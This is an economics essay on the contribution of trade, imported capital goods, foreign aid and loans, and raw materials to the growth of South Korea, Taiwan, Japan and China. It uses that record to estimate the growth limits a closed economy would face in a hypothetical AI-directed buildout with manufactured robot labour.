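Economists estimate trade's contribution to growth by building a model of an economy, changing its trade barriers and comparing the result with what happened. Connolly and Yi (2015), in *How Much of South Korea's Growth Miracle Can Be Explained by Trade*, did this for South Korea and found that tariff cuts explain 17% of its catch-up with the G7 countries in manufacturing value added per worker (the value of output minus the materials and parts used up, divided by the number of workers). The 17% is a share of that catch-up, not of South Korea's GDP growth.

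A draft, Connolly and Yi (2009), gives the design in detail. The model has two economies, South Korea and the G7, and matches their manufacturing industries as they were in 1963. Firms make consumer goods in two stages, which the two economies can divide between them, and they can import equipment. Three reforms then take place:

- South Korea lets exporters import parts and equipment free of tariffs.
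- South Korea cuts its general tariff from about 40% to 13%.
- The G7 countries cut theirs from about 14% to 5%.

South Korean value added per worker rose from 17% of the G7 level in 1963 to about 39% in 1995. In the draft, the three reforms together raise it to 20%, which is 21% of the catch-up when growth is measured in logarithms. That share rises to 32% if firms could also use the duty-free imports to make goods for the home market, which was illegal but often happened. Over the 32 years, the published estimate of 17% of the catch-up and the draft's 32% would correspond to roughly 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points of annual growth per worker.

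The combined effect of the three reforms was nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, because a product that crosses the border at several stages benefits from each cut. Without trade in equipment, the combined effect would have been about a third smaller.

These estimates are much less informative about a closed economy than they may seem. Connolly and Yi compare high tariffs with low ones, whereas a closed economy has no trade at all. Their model covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out how South Korea would have obtained oil or cotton, and it does not allow the country to borrow. The American Economic Association's *Can trade policy drive economic development?* (2015) reports that Connolly and Yi regard 17% as a lower bound. They hold technology fixed, so firms learn nothing from foreign customers, and better jobs do not lead anyone to stay in school longer.

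The model also leaves out Ventura's mechanism. Capital earns the same share of income in every industry, so a country cannot raise its return on capital by moving into industries that rely more on capital. In the model, trade makes South Korea richer only because each economy concentrates on the products and stages it makes relatively well. If Ventura's mechanism explains any of the boom, that part is in addition to the 17%.

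However, the draft overstates the trade that the reforms created. It predicts manufacturing exports of 1.66 times the industry's value added, but the actual figure was 0.92. A model in which exports responded less to tariffs might well attribute even less of the catch-up to trade.

### Internal and external barriers in China

China had high barriers inside the country as well as at its borders. In *Trade, Migration, and Productivity*, Tombe and Zhu (2019) modelled the barriers to moving goods between provinces and across the national border, and the barriers to people moving between provinces and between farming and other work. They estimate that the fall in all these barriers accounts for 36% of the growth in output per worker in 2000–05, the years around China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In an earlier draft (Tombe and Zhu, 2015), they estimated the share at about two-fifths.

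Cheaper trade and easier migration within China mattered more than cheaper trade with foreigners, so the latter must account for less than half of the 36%. This is a modest share for a period when Chinese exports were booming. As with South Korea, it measures the effect of lowering barriers that were already low enough to allow a lot of trade. It doesn't measure how much China would have lost without any foreign trade.

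The internal part carries over to a closed economy more easily. The world as a whole has no outside trading partners, but countries trade a great deal with each other and could still gain by removing tariffs, border delays and limits on migration. Each barrier can be removed only once, so removing them could raise growth for some years but not indefinitely.

### Country size and world growth

If trade matters mainly because it gives access to a larger market, large countries should gain less from it. The economists Alberto Alesina, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found this pattern across many countries. Openness to trade was associated with faster growth, but the association was weaker in larger countries. This evidence is only suggestive, because open countries may also differ from closed ones in other ways that help them grow.

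In Ventura's 2005 model, the market-size benefit of trade could shrink quickly as a country's share of the world economy grows. If doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2.14 instead of 2, a figure chosen for illustration, then moving from complete isolation to completely free trade raises income by 74% in a country with 0.4% of the world economy, as South Korea had in 1960. The gain would be 42% for a country with 3%, as Japan had in 1950, and 21% for one with 15%. The world as a whole would gain nothing, because it is already the whole market. Losing an outside economy therefore looks less serious for the world than it would have been for South Korea.

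The world's own growth record is the only direct evidence on an economy of that size. Ventura reports Maddison's estimates of growth in output per person:

| Period | World output per person, growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.53% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30% |
| 1913–50 | 0.91% |
| 1950–73 | 2.93% |
| 1973–98 | 1.33% |

With world population growing by nearly 2% a year in 1950–73, total world output grew by just under 5% a year. This was about half the rate of the four catch-up economies, even though it was the best of these periods for world growth and Japan and much of Western Europe were catching up at the time. Japan's economy was still small enough that its 9.3% growth added only about half a percentage point to the world growth rate.

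A closed economy could grow faster than 5%. That figure reflects a world in which much of the output came from the United States and other leading countries, which had nobody to copy, and many poor countries invested little. The workforce could also expand only as fast as the population.

### If labour can be manufactured

Now suppose that factories can build robots able to do any job, each at a constant cost c, measured in units of output. For simplicity, leave out human workers, whom the robots would eventually far outnumber. Investors can put their total capital V into machines or robots, so

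V = K + c × L

where L is now the number of robots. Investors will add whichever earns more until both earn the same return. With the production function above, this happens when a fraction α of their capital is in machines and the other 1 − α is in robots. Substituting K = αV and L = (1 − α)V/c gives

Y = B × V, where B = A × α^α × ((1 − α)/c)^(1−α)

B stays the same however large V becomes. Doubling total capital doubles output without lowering the return, even though the economy is closed and its techniques have not improved.

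The shirt and steel example gives the same result. Suppose the closed world starts with 100 robots and 200 machines, and a robot costs as much as three machines. Each robot earns the wage of 15, or 5 per machine's worth of investment, which is also what each machine earns. Investors then double both, to 200 robots and 400 machines, and the factories make twice as many shirts and twice as much steel. If buyers want the two goods in the same proportions as before, prices need not change and the return is still 5. South Korea needed foreign customers because it was adding machines faster than workers and had to shift towards steel, but an economy that can add robots as fast as machines doesn't need to make that shift.

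The result depends on every input being reproducible. Suppose some input, such as land, a mineral or work that only people can do, stays fixed and receives a constant share f of income. Output is then proportional to V^(1−f), and the return is proportional to V^(−f). The next table gives the return as a percentage of its starting level. The last row is the ordinary economy with a fixed human workforce.

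| Fixed input's share of income | Capital doubles | Capital grows 10-fold | Capital grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| 20% | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| 60% | 66% | 25% | 6% |

A small fixed share therefore does little harm to a buildout that expands tenfold, but a 20% share matters well before the buildout reaches that size. Better techniques can offset the fall if efficiency grows at the rate of capital growth multiplied by the fixed share. If capital grows by 20% a year, efficiency must grow by 1% a year for a 5% share and by 4% for a 20% share. The 1% rate is within the range of the East Asian accounts, and the 4% rate is close to Zhu's estimate for China, which had richer countries to copy.

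Economies of scale also become more important as the share of fixed inputs falls. Today they would have to be enormous to prevent diminishing returns, but with a share of only 5%, it would be enough if doubling all inputs multiplied output by slightly more than 2.07.

The table could be too optimistic because it assumes that the fixed input's share of income never changes. If every robot needs a certain amount of a scarce metal and nothing can replace it, the metal's price and share of income will rise as robots multiply. The cost c would then rise too, and growth could end up limited by mine output. The same would happen if even a few essential jobs still needed people.

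The algebra also assumes that output can take any form, whether robots, looms or power stations, but a closed economy can add looms only as fast as its own machine makers can build them.

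## Counting the machines and know-how bought abroad

South Korea and Taiwan bought looms, generators and machine tools from Japan, Europe and the United States. How much they gained from this depends on what share of their equipment they imported and how much more the same equipment would have cost at home.

### The foreign share of equipment

A country's dependence on foreign machinery is better measured by comparing machinery imports with total equipment spending than with GDP. Most of GDP is consumption, and much of investment goes into buildings and roads, which a country has to build for itself. South Korea spent a little over 9% of GDP on imported capital goods in 1968, near the start of its boom, and invested about 27% of GDP in total. If 40% of that investment went to equipment, equipment spending was 10.8% of GDP, and imports supplied more than four fifths of it.

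The table makes the same calculation for other years and countries, always assuming that equipment makes up 40% of investment.

| Economy | Period | Imported machinery, share of GDP | All investment, share of GDP | Imported share of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | early 1960s | 2–4% | about 13% | 40–75% |
| South Korea | 1968 | just over 9% | about 27% | about 85% |
| Taiwan | mid-1960s | about 5% | about 20% | about 65% |
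| Japan | 1960 | about 1% | about 30% | under 10% |
| Japan | 1970 | about 1% | about 35% | under 10% |
| China | 1985 | about 5% | about 30% | about 40% |

The South Korean import figures come from Victor Norman's comment, published with Dani Rodrik's *Getting interventions right* (1995). The 1968 investment rate comes from Douglas Irwin's *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (2021). *The Quantitative Importance of Openness in Development* (Cai, Ravikumar and Riezman, 2014) puts capital goods at 26% of Taiwan's imports in the two decades after the 1962 trade reforms, and total imports were about a fifth of GDP. The Japanese and Chinese rows use rounded official statistics. The last column is only a rough guide. If equipment made up half of investment, South Korea's share in 1968 would be about two thirds. China's figure is probably too high, because trade statistics count cars, household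 appliances and many parts as machinery.

Japan is the best evidence in the catch-up record that a country can grow fast without buying most of its machines abroad. Its first modern cotton mills ran on British equipment, but by 1929 its own industry was good enough that Platt Brothers, a leading British maker of textile machinery, bought rights to an automatic loom designed by the Toyoda company. When Japan's post-war boom began, its machine industry could supply more than nine tenths of the country's equipment, and the economy still grew by about 9.3% a year. South Korea began to follow the same path in 1973, when its government steered investment into machinery, shipbuilding and steel. Much of that change is hard to see in later trade figures, because they also count the electronic parts that South Korean factories imported and assembled for export.

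A country's dependence on imported capital goods reflects its industries as well as its income. *Capital Goods Trade, Relative Prices, and Economic Development* (Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi, 2017) reports that Malawi imports 14 times as many capital goods as it makes, while the United States imports just over half as many as it makes. Australia is also rich but specializes in other industries, and it imports almost twice as many as it makes.

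Most countries can import equipment only because a few others make it. According to Mutreja and colleagues, ten countries produce almost 80% of the world's capital goods, while sixteen produce 80% of world GDP. Eaton and Kortum, in *Trade in capital goods*, found that the main exporters of equipment also do most of the world's research. A latecomer that buys a foreign machine therefore also buys some of the results of foreign research. Eaton and Kortum attribute about a quarter of the productivity differences between countries to differences in the relative price of equipment, and about half of that to barriers to trade.

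### Did machines pull exports up, or exports pull machines in?

Foreign machine makers wanted to be paid in dollars or yen, which South Korea and Taiwan could not print. Economists disagree about whether the need to buy machines drove the two countries' exports or whether their export success came first.

Rodrik argues that the boom in South Korea and Taiwan began with investment, which rose in both countries from about 10% of GDP in the late 1950s to 30% in 1980. Neither country was good at making capital goods, so as investment rose they imported more, and they had to export more to pay for those imports. Exports were too small at first to have driven growth, at less than 5% of GDP in South Korea and barely over 10% in Taiwan around 1960.

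He also finds that exporting had not become much more profitable. His measure for South Korea compares what exporters earned, including subsidies and tax breaks, with prices at home. In 1964–65, as the export boom began, it was at most 10% higher than in the previous couple of years and lower than in 1959–60. By the mid-1970s, the ratio of exports to GDP was nearly ten times its level in the early 1960s, yet exporting was less profitable. In his view, investment took off because governments subsidized and coordinated projects that depended on one another. A steel user and a steelmaker, for example, might each be profitable only if the other existed.

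Irwin puts more weight on the reforms of 1964–65. In the 1950s the government had kept the won artificially expensive, partly to get more dollars from the American military and partly to make foreign equipment cheap. That made exporting unprofitable, so the country earned few dollars of its own and officials had to ration them. In May 1964 the government devalued the won from an official rate of 130 per dollar to 255. A shirt maker who sold $100 of goods abroad could now get 25,500 won instead of 13,000. A $1,000 loom also rose from 130,000 to 255,000 won, but exporters could import machines and materials duty-free and borrow at 6.5% when the ordinary bank rate was 16.5%. Exports grew from $120 million in 1964 to $1 billion in 1970.

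The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Some of the devaluation replaced subsidies that exporters already received, and inflation had reduced the real value of their earnings, so Rodrik's measure changed much less than the official exchange rate. Rodrik accepts that exports could not have boomed with a badly overvalued currency or high barriers to imported inputs. Irwin does not claim that exports alone explain growth, and notes that investment rose sharply after the government let banks pay savers higher interest in 1965.

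Timing is a problem for Rodrik's explanation. Norman points out that South Korean exports rose from about 2% of GDP in the early 1960s to 6% in 1965, but imports of capital goods stayed at 2–4% until 1966 and jumped to about 7% only in 1967. The first wave of exports seems to have replaced American aid rather than paid for a surge in capital goods imports. When those imports did surge, exports covered only part of the cost, and foreign loans covered much of the rest.

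If Rodrik is right that the original push came from profitable projects at home, a world with no outside economy could have such projects too. But if the reforms were decisive, they worked by giving firms access to foreign buyers and machines, which such a world would lack.

### Paying for know-how

A machine is of little use to a firm that cannot install, run and repair it. Latecomers could buy the necessary knowledge in several forms. A licence gave a firm the right to make a foreign design and usually included the drawings. Firms could hire foreign engineers to advise on a project or train staff. Under a turnkey contract, a foreign company designed and built a whole plant and handed it over in working order.

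The South Korean steelmaker POSCO bought machines and know-how together from Japan. In 1969 Japan agreed to finance about $124 million of equipment and services for the first stage of POSCO's steelworks at Pohang. Japanese steel companies helped plan the works, advised on construction and trained Korean staff. The plant opened in 1973 with capacity for about a million tonnes of steel a year, so the foreign package cost roughly $120 per tonne of annual capacity. The package was worth slightly more than South Korea's total exports in 1964 and about an eighth of its exports in 1970.

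Other purchases were far cheaper. In the early 1950s, the company that became Sony agreed to pay the American firm Western Electric $25,000 for a transistor licence. The price of a licence is therefore a poor measure of what the knowledge was worth to the buyer. This matters most for Japan, which made most of its own machines but relied heavily on foreign designs.

Firms could also struggle to use knowledge they had paid for. Rodrik describes how Hyundai, a South Korean conglomerate, entered shipbuilding with a design from a Scottish firm. The Scottish yard had room to build only half a ship at a time, so its design called for two halves. When Hyundai built the halves, they did not quite fit together. It then bought designs from European consultants, who would not guarantee the ships' capacity. Japanese suppliers would sell it engines, but apparently at a higher price than Japanese shipyards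 paid. Hyundai eventually set up its own design and engine-making departments, which paid off only because it was building so many ships.

Much of the skill in shipbuilding was in the heads of people who had already built ships, and Hyundai had to develop it by practice. *Capital Goods Imports and Economic Growth* (2007) makes a related argument that a country uses imported machines more efficiently if it also has a fairly well-developed machine industry of its own. If so, some of the benefit that seems to come from foreign equipment depends on local skill.

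The price of an advanced machine already includes a payment for the research behind it, so adding the full value of its technology on top would count part of the contribution twice. Licences and engineers' fees are separate purchases, so they can be added without double counting.

### What happens when machines cost twice as much

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, saves 30% of its output and has capital worth 200, of which 5% wears out each year. A new factory needs equal amounts of machines and buildings, and one unit of either costs 1. The country's savings of 30 then buy 15 units of each, so its capital grows by 15% (30/200) before wear and 10% after.

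Now suppose all the machines were imported and home-made ones cost twice as much. If trade stops, a unit of machines and a unit of buildings together cost 3 instead of 2. The same savings buy only 10 units of each, so investment falls by a third. Capital then grows by 20/200 − 5% = 5% a year, half the earlier rate. Growth falls by more than investment because the same amount of capital still wears out each year.

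The general formula is

growth of capital = (saving rate × output) / (price of capital goods × capital) − rate of wear

where the price is an average for machines and buildings, measured against the price of everything else, and capital is a physical quantity. In the example this price rises from 1 to 1.5.

The effect on output depends on who does the work. If capital receives 40% of income and people do the rest, the fall of 5 points in capital growth lowers output growth by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points at first. That gap later closes, because a country with less capital gets a higher return on what it adds. In the long run, income is lower but grows as fast as it would have done with cheap machines:

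long-run income without cheap machines ÷ income with them = (price ratio)^(−α/(1−α))

If capital's share, α, is 0.4 and the price ratio is 1.5, income ends up about 24% lower. If robots do all the work and every input is reproducible, as in the previous section's calculation, output grows as fast as capital, and the same price ratio permanently lowers the growth rate from 10% to 5%. So an economy that can manufacture its workforce is more sensitive to the price of machines than South Korea was.

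Cai and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate how South Korea would have developed without access to cheaper capital goods. In their model, people can work with a traditional technique that needs no machines or a modern one that does. The price of investment goods relative to consumption goods fell from about 1.32 in 1970 to 0.72 in 2007. When they hold it at the higher level, income per person in 2007 is 20% lower, and workers take 12 years longer to move into modern industry. South Korea invests about a fifth of its output in 2007 in both cases, but that share buys almost twice as much when capital goods are cheap.

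A loss of 20% over 37 years is about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, which is modest for a country that grew as fast as South Korea. The estimate may be too high because it attributes the whole fall in price to openness, although South Korean machine makers were also becoming more efficient. But it could be much too low for a country with no trade at all, because it starts from the price in 1969, when South Korea already imported most of its equipment. Nobody knows what South Korean firms would have charged for machines they had never made.

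Prices elsewhere give some idea of the gap. Lee (1994) reports in *Capital Goods Imports and Long-Run Growth* that in 1980 machinery cost 41% more relative to food in the poorest countries than in the United States, and 64% more in the next-poorest group. Mutreja and colleagues find that machines cost about the same everywhere, but consumer goods and services are cheaper in poor countries. Both findings mean that a poor country must give up more consumption for each machine. These prices come from countries that can import, so they too understate what a closed economy would pay.

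Lee also tested the link with growth directly, using data from 89 countries over 1960–85. He divided each country's machinery imports from rich countries by the rest of its investment, and compared countries with similar starting income, schooling, population growth and total investment. Countries with a ratio 0.1 higher grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. The difference rose to 0.7 points when he used only the differences in imports that land area, distance from trading partners and tariffs could explain. Total imports made no clear difference once he accounted for machinery.

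In 1968 South Korea's imported machinery was about half as large as the rest of its investment. Taken literally, Lee's estimates imply that a ratio of 0.5 adds 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. The upper figure probably includes other advantages, since a country close to rich markets gains more than access to machines. Lee's measure also counts buildings as domestic capital goods, so it cannot separate the benefit of foreign machines from the benefit of buying more machines and fewer buildings.

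The effect appears only in developing countries. Among the 21 developed countries in the sample, those that imported more of their capital goods grew slightly more slowly. That group is small, but the result fits the idea that foreign machines help mainly where local ones are poor or unavailable.

### Starting with the machine industry inside

A worldwide AI-directed buildout would start with all the world's existing machine industries, so having no outside supplier would not suddenly double the price of equipment. In this respect it resembles Japan, and Lee's results for rich countries suggest that it would lose little of the benefit that poor countries got from imported machines.

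The world as a whole would have difficulty adding machines as quickly as a country that can import them. South Korea's imports of capital goods rose from at most 4% of GDP in 1966 to just over 9% in 1968. GDP was also growing quickly, so the value of these imports must have risen at least two and a half times in two years, or by nearly 60% a year. For the world to increase its use of new machines as quickly, its machine makers would have to raise their own output at that rate, partly by converting factories that now make cars or household appliances.

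If investors tried to buy machines faster than manufacturers could make them, prices would rise. In the example above, a doubling of machine prices would cut the growth of capital from 10% to 5%, whether the cause was a trade embargo or a long queue of buyers. Higher prices would also make it profitable to build more machine factories, which is how a closed economy would end the shortage. A single country undertaking a buildout could also order machines from abroad, until its orders strained manufacturers there too.

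Machines could also become cheaper without an outside economy. In Lee's model of a closed economy, machines alone make new machines, while consumer goods also need workers, whose number is fixed, so machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods as capital accumulates. Automation could have a similar effect by removing the cost of human labour from machine shops. If the price of machines in the example fell by half instead of doubling, the same savings would buy 20 units each of machines and buildings, and capital would grow by 15% a year instead of 10%. South Korea got cheaper machines largely from abroad, but a closed economy would have to improve its own machine industry to get them.

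Know-how is harder to assess. AI systems might spread the best existing methods faster than licences and visiting engineers did, because a system that solved a problem at one shipyard could pass the solution to all the others. But with machines that nobody has built before, someone would still have to work out what goes wrong, as Hyundai did when the two halves of a ship did not fit together.

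## Counting the foreign aid, loans and investment

South Korea could invest much more than it saved during its boom because American aid and foreign loans paid for the imports that its exports did not cover. The world as a whole has no outside lender. Whether that matters depends on how much of the catch-up boom foreigners financed. They financed a large share in South Korea in the 1960s and almost none in Japan, while China lent more to foreigners than it received from them.

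### Net and gross finance

A country that invests more than it saves must get the difference from abroad. Economists call this difference foreign saving. It equals the deficit on the current account, which records trade together with the income and gifts that cross the border:

foreign saving = investment − national saving = current-account deficit

Foreign saving divided by investment is the share of new factories, machines and buildings that the outside economy financed. The money can arrive as aid, loans or direct investment, in which a foreign company builds or buys a business it controls.

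Gross inflows overstate this share because money also flows out. Suppose a country invests 25 and saves 17 in a year. It receives 12 in loans and 2 in direct investment, but repays 3 of old loans and adds 3 to its reserves. The gross inflow is 14, but foreigners have financed only 8 of the investment. In South Korea, new foreign loans came to almost 10% of gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP) in 1971, according to Frank, Kim and Westphal in *Foreign Capital and the Exchange Rate Regime*. The current-account deficit that year was 8.7% of GNP.

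Grants cause the opposite error. Statisticians usually count them as income, so a country that invests its grants appears to have saved the money itself. Estimating what the country would lose without an outside economy requires counting those grants as foreign saving instead. Collins and Park (1989) put South Korea's foreign saving in 1967–71 at 10% of GNP in *Korea's Rapid Growth*, but the yearly deficits they give in *Savings and Investment* (1989) average only 6.9%. Grants probably explain most of the gap.

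### Foreign finance in each country

The table shows foreign saving, including grants, as a share of investment. A negative figure means the country lent or invested more abroad than it received.

| Economy | Period | Foreign saving, share of investment | Main form |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1962–66 | 53% | American aid |
| South Korea | 1967–71 | 39% | loans |
| South Korea | 1972–76 | 23% | loans |
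| South Korea | 1977–81 | 18% | loans |
| South Korea | 1980–2000 | close to 0 | – |
| Taiwan | 1951–66 | about a third | American aid |
| Taiwan | 1980–2000 | about −30% | – |
| Japan | 1950–73 | close to 0 | – |
| Singapore | 1970s | a quarter to a third | direct investment |
| China | 1985–2004 | negative | – |

The South Korean figures up to 1981 come from Collins and Park. The first Taiwanese figure uses the estimate in Scitovsky's *Economic Development in Taiwan and South Korea* (1985) that aid averaged 5.1% of GNP, and assumes an investment rate of 15%. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan in 1980–2000 are based on Gourinchas and Jeanne's *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2009) and assume that Taiwan invested about a quarter of its GDP. The Japanese and Singaporean rows use rounded official statistics.

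South Korea depended even more on foreign money before its boom. Irwin reports that between 1953 and 1961 American aid financed about 70% of its imports and 75% of its fixed investment, yet the economy grew by only 4–5% a year. According to K-Developedia, an online library on South Korean development, about 77% of the aid in the 1950s came as food, raw materials and other consumable goods. Food aid can free a country's own money to buy machines, but Scitovsky quotes a judgement that the government at the time cared more about raising consumption than about future output.

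South Korea borrowed as aid shrank. Frank and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the loans in 1968–71 were commercial, mostly credit from the foreign firms that sold the country equipment. The loans paid for some of the machines counted in the previous section, so they are not a separate gain.

Taiwan received nearly $4 billion of American aid between 1950 and 1967, of which 60% was military and 90% was a gift, according to Lee and Chang's *US Aid and Taiwan* (2014). State enterprises received 92% of the dollar loans, mainly for electricity, mining, industry and transport. Until 1963–64, aid covered about 80% of Taiwan's trade deficit, according to Taiwan Today. Scitovsky thinks the aid may have been crucial in the early 1950s for controlling inflation and keeping the government in power, but doubts that it sped up growth after that, since it only offset Taiwan's unusually high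 military spending.

Later growth in Taiwan and South Korea supports his view. Between 1965 and 1981, Taiwan's GNP grew by 9.4% a year and South Korea's by 8.7%, even though foreign loans contributed nothing to Taiwan's investment and a sizable amount to South Korea's.

Japan ran current-account deficits of 1 or 2% of GDP in some years of its boom and surpluses in others. The World Bank lent it about $860 million between 1953 and 1966, partly for the first high-speed railway. These loans averaged less than 0.2% of GDP a year, while Japan's total investment was about 30% of GDP.

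Singapore relied much more on foreign companies, whose direct investment equalled roughly a sixth of its fixed investment in the 1970s and over a quarter in the late 1980s. By then the country saved more than 40% of its income, partly through compulsory pension contributions, and no longer needed a net inflow of foreign money.

China attracted foreign companies while lending abroad. Prasad, Rajan and Subramanian (2007), in *Foreign Capital and Economic Growth*, found that the country ran a surplus in each period they examined between 1970 and 2004. Over those years it received almost as much direct investment as the whole group of other fast-growing developing countries. China could have paid for the foreign-owned factories from its own savings, so the companies' techniques and customers must have been worth more to it than their money.

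### Foreign capital and growth across countries

Most developing countries have financed their own capital. Joshua Aizenman, Brian Pinto and Artur Radziwill compared the capital these countries could have built from their own saving with the capital they actually had. According to Gourinchas and Jeanne, the comparison showed that about 90% of the capital was self-financed, and that countries with a higher self-financed share grew faster in the 1990s.

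Prasad and colleagues studied 59 developing countries over 1970–2004, allowing for differences in starting income, life expectancy, trade policy, government budgets and institutions. Countries whose reliance on foreign saving was lower by 1% of GDP grew about 0.1 percentage points a year faster. Among countries with high investment, those that depended less on foreign capital grew about one percentage point faster than the rest.

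Taken literally, this would mean South Korea could have grown a full percentage point faster in 1967–71 by refusing its foreign saving of 10% of GNP, which is hard to believe. When Prasad and colleagues compared countries with the same saving rate, the relationship disappeared, which suggests fast-growing countries needed less foreign money because they saved more. The pattern also did not hold among rich countries or in the 1970s, when countries with larger deficits mostly grew faster.

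Prasad and colleagues suggest two reasons why foreign money might help poor countries less than expected. These countries' banks may be unable to channel it to good projects, and the inflow can raise the value of the currency, which hurts exporters.

Gourinchas and Jeanne found that developing countries with faster productivity growth tended to receive lower net capital inflows between 1980 and 2000. Across the 68 countries they studied, each extra percentage point of annual productivity growth went with net inflows lower by about 0.8% of GDP. South Korea invested 34% of GDP with almost no net inflow, while Madagascar invested 3% and received 7%, even though its productivity was falling. Standard theory predicts the opposite pattern, because investment pays well where productivity is growing quickly and people there can borrow against their higher future incomes. Gourinchas and Jeanne trace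 the discrepancy to saving, which was much higher in fast-growing countries than the theory predicts.

Large deficits are also risky. Cavallo, Eichengreen and Panizza, in *Can Countries Rely on Foreign Saving for Investment and Economic Development?*, find that long periods of heavy foreign borrowing usually end abruptly, with a sharp slowdown in investment. When the aftermath is included, heavy borrowers grow more slowly than countries that rely on their own saving.

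These studies make it implausible that foreign money was a general requirement for fast growth. They are weaker evidence about the first years of a boom, before saving has risen. Gourinchas and Jeanne's data begin in 1980, after South Korea had done most of its heavy borrowing.

### South Korea's boom without foreign saving

A simple calculation gives an idea of what South Korea would have lost. If growth falls in proportion to investment, then

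growth lost = growth rate × foreign saving ÷ investment

In 1967–71, GNP grew by 9.7% a year, investment was 25.4% of GNP and foreign saving was 10.0% of GNP. If growth falls in proportion to investment, removing the foreign saving lowers annual growth by 9.7 × 10.0/25.4 = 3.8 percentage points. In 1977–81, growth was 5.7%, investment 31.0% and foreign saving 5.6%, so the loss is 1.0 point. Collins and Park use a similar method and get somewhat larger losses of 4.8 and 1.5 points, which they describe as indicative only.

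The proportional method suits an economy with surplus labour, where farm workers cannot take factory jobs until someone builds the factories. It exaggerates the loss if more workers and better techniques would have raised output anyway. In that case only capital's own contribution falls, and

growth lost = capital's share of income × foreign saving ÷ capital stock

Suppose capital receives 30% of income, as in Young's accounts, and is worth 1.5 times annual output in the early period and twice that output in the later one. The loss is then 0.3 × 10.0/1.5 = 2.0 points in the early period and 0.3 × 5.6/2 = 0.8 points in the later period.

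| Period | Actual growth | Growth without foreign saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 9.7% | 5.9–7.7% |
| 1977–81 | 5.7% | 4.7–4.9% |

Both methods assume that South Koreans would have saved the same amount without foreign lenders. The government might have raised taxes or made saving more attractive, which would have reduced the loss. By the later period, the country would also have owed no interest on earlier loans.

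### When a small inflow matters more

The calculation treats a dollar from abroad as equal to a dollar saved at home. The foreign dollar could be worth more if a shortage of foreign currency was holding up investment. Collins and Park report that each unit of South Korean investment in 1970 required 0.39 units of imports, so a $100 project needed $39 in foreign currency, and local builders and suppliers could provide the other $61. If those builders and suppliers stood idle because nobody could pay for the imports, an extra dollar of foreign currency would allow about $2.60 of investment (1/0.39).

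On that reasoning, losing foreign saving of 10% of GNP would have cut investment by 26% of GNP, which is more than South Korea invested in 1967–71. The effect must have been smaller, because the country could have exported more or imported less. But it had few luxuries to give up, since consumer goods made up less than 5% of its imports. Irwin's history shows that a shortage of aid could eventually help. The United States withheld aid in the early 1960s to press the government into the 1964 devaluation, which encouraged exports.

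Foreign money can also bring techniques, sometimes at little cost. American technical assistance sent nearly 3,000 Taiwanese engineers, technicians and other staff abroad for training and brought American experts to Taiwan. Spending on technical cooperation was only $30 million between 1951 and 1968, according to Lee and Chang's figures. A measure based on foreign saving would leave out almost all of the value of this assistance.

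Direct investment is the form of foreign funding most likely to bring techniques, but South Korea and Taiwan received little of it. Scitovsky reports that it made up 6.5% of fixed investment in Taiwanese manufacturing in 1967–75. South Korea's share was similarly small until 1972, when it rose to about 20%. South Korean shipyards learned partly by hiring Norwegians whose own yards had closed, which required no foreign owner.

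Singapore's experience suggests a larger benefit, but researchers comparing many countries have had trouble finding one. The economist Ellen McGrattan cites a survey of cross-country studies, only one of which found that direct investment raised growth. She argues that weak results are to be expected while countries are still opening up to foreign capital, and do not show that such capital has no benefit.

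### Saving in a closed economy

The world cannot run a current-account deficit, so its investment must equal its own saving. Gourinchas and Jeanne point out that when productivity starts to grow faster in a closed economy, new projects become more profitable, but total investment rises only if higher interest rates lead people to save more.

South Korea's record casts some doubt on that mechanism. Collins and Park tested household saving over 1965–82 and found no clear effect of interest rates, although 18 years of data could easily be too few to detect one. Income mattered much more. Households spent about 88% of income they expected to last but only 55% of temporary gains, so saving jumped whenever growth exceeded expectations. Household saving rose from 5% of GNP in 1966–68 to 15% in 1977–79.

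Saving seems to have followed growth as much as it caused it, and foreign finance funded investment until saving caught up. South Korea's national saving averaged 25.5% of GNP in 1977–81, almost exactly the share the country had been investing ten years earlier. A closed economy would have to fund the first round of investment itself, by consuming less or cutting other investment.

The catch-up countries eventually saved a large share of their income. Birdsall notes that saving and investment rates in the East Asian boom economies were almost twice those of other regions. South Korea's national saving rose from 8% of GNP in 1962–66 to 29% in 1978. Japan saved nearly 40% of its income around 1970, and China saved about half by 2010. The world saves a little over a quarter.

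Suppose the world's capital is worth three times its annual output and 5% of that capital wears out each year. If the world saves 27% of its output, its capital grows by 0.27/3 − 5% = 4% a year. If it saved 45%, its capital would grow by 10% a year. Output could keep growing that fast only if factories could manufacture the workforce too and no other input ran short.

An AI-directed buildout might raise the saving rate by itself, because more income would go to the owners of machines, who could reinvest it as the factory owners do in Lewis's model. In its early years, the AI-directed sector could also borrow from the rest of the economy to grow much faster than its own profits would allow, but people outside the sector would have to consume less or build less for themselves.

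## Counting the raw materials: China and world supply after 2000

Factories, power stations and robots take steel, copper and fuel to build, regardless of who finances them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan imported most of these materials, and for most of their booms they bought too little to make them scarce. China's purchases after 2000 were much larger relative to world supply, so its boom is the best evidence in the catch-up record of how mines respond when one economy's demand outgrows their output.

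### From Japan's share to China's

Japan built its post-war steel industry mainly on imported iron ore and coking coal. Its steel output rose from about 5 million tonnes in 1950 to 93 million in 1970. Over the same period, world output rose from 189 million to 595 million tonnes, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Japan's share therefore grew from under 3% to about 16%.

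At the start of the 2000s, before its fastest decade of growth, China already made 15% of the world's steel, roughly the share Japan had at the end of its own boom. Holloway, Roberts and Rush (2010), in *China's Steel Industry*, report that China's output then grew by close to 20% a year and reached about 45% of the world total by 2010.

| China's share of world total | About 2000 | 2010 | Latest |
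|---|---|---|---|
| Steel output | 15% | about 45% | 52% (2025) |
| Refined copper use | about 12% | about 38% | 58% (2020) |
| Aluminium use | about 14% | about 40% | about 60% (output, 2024) |
| Coal use | about 30% | about 48% | over half (2020) |

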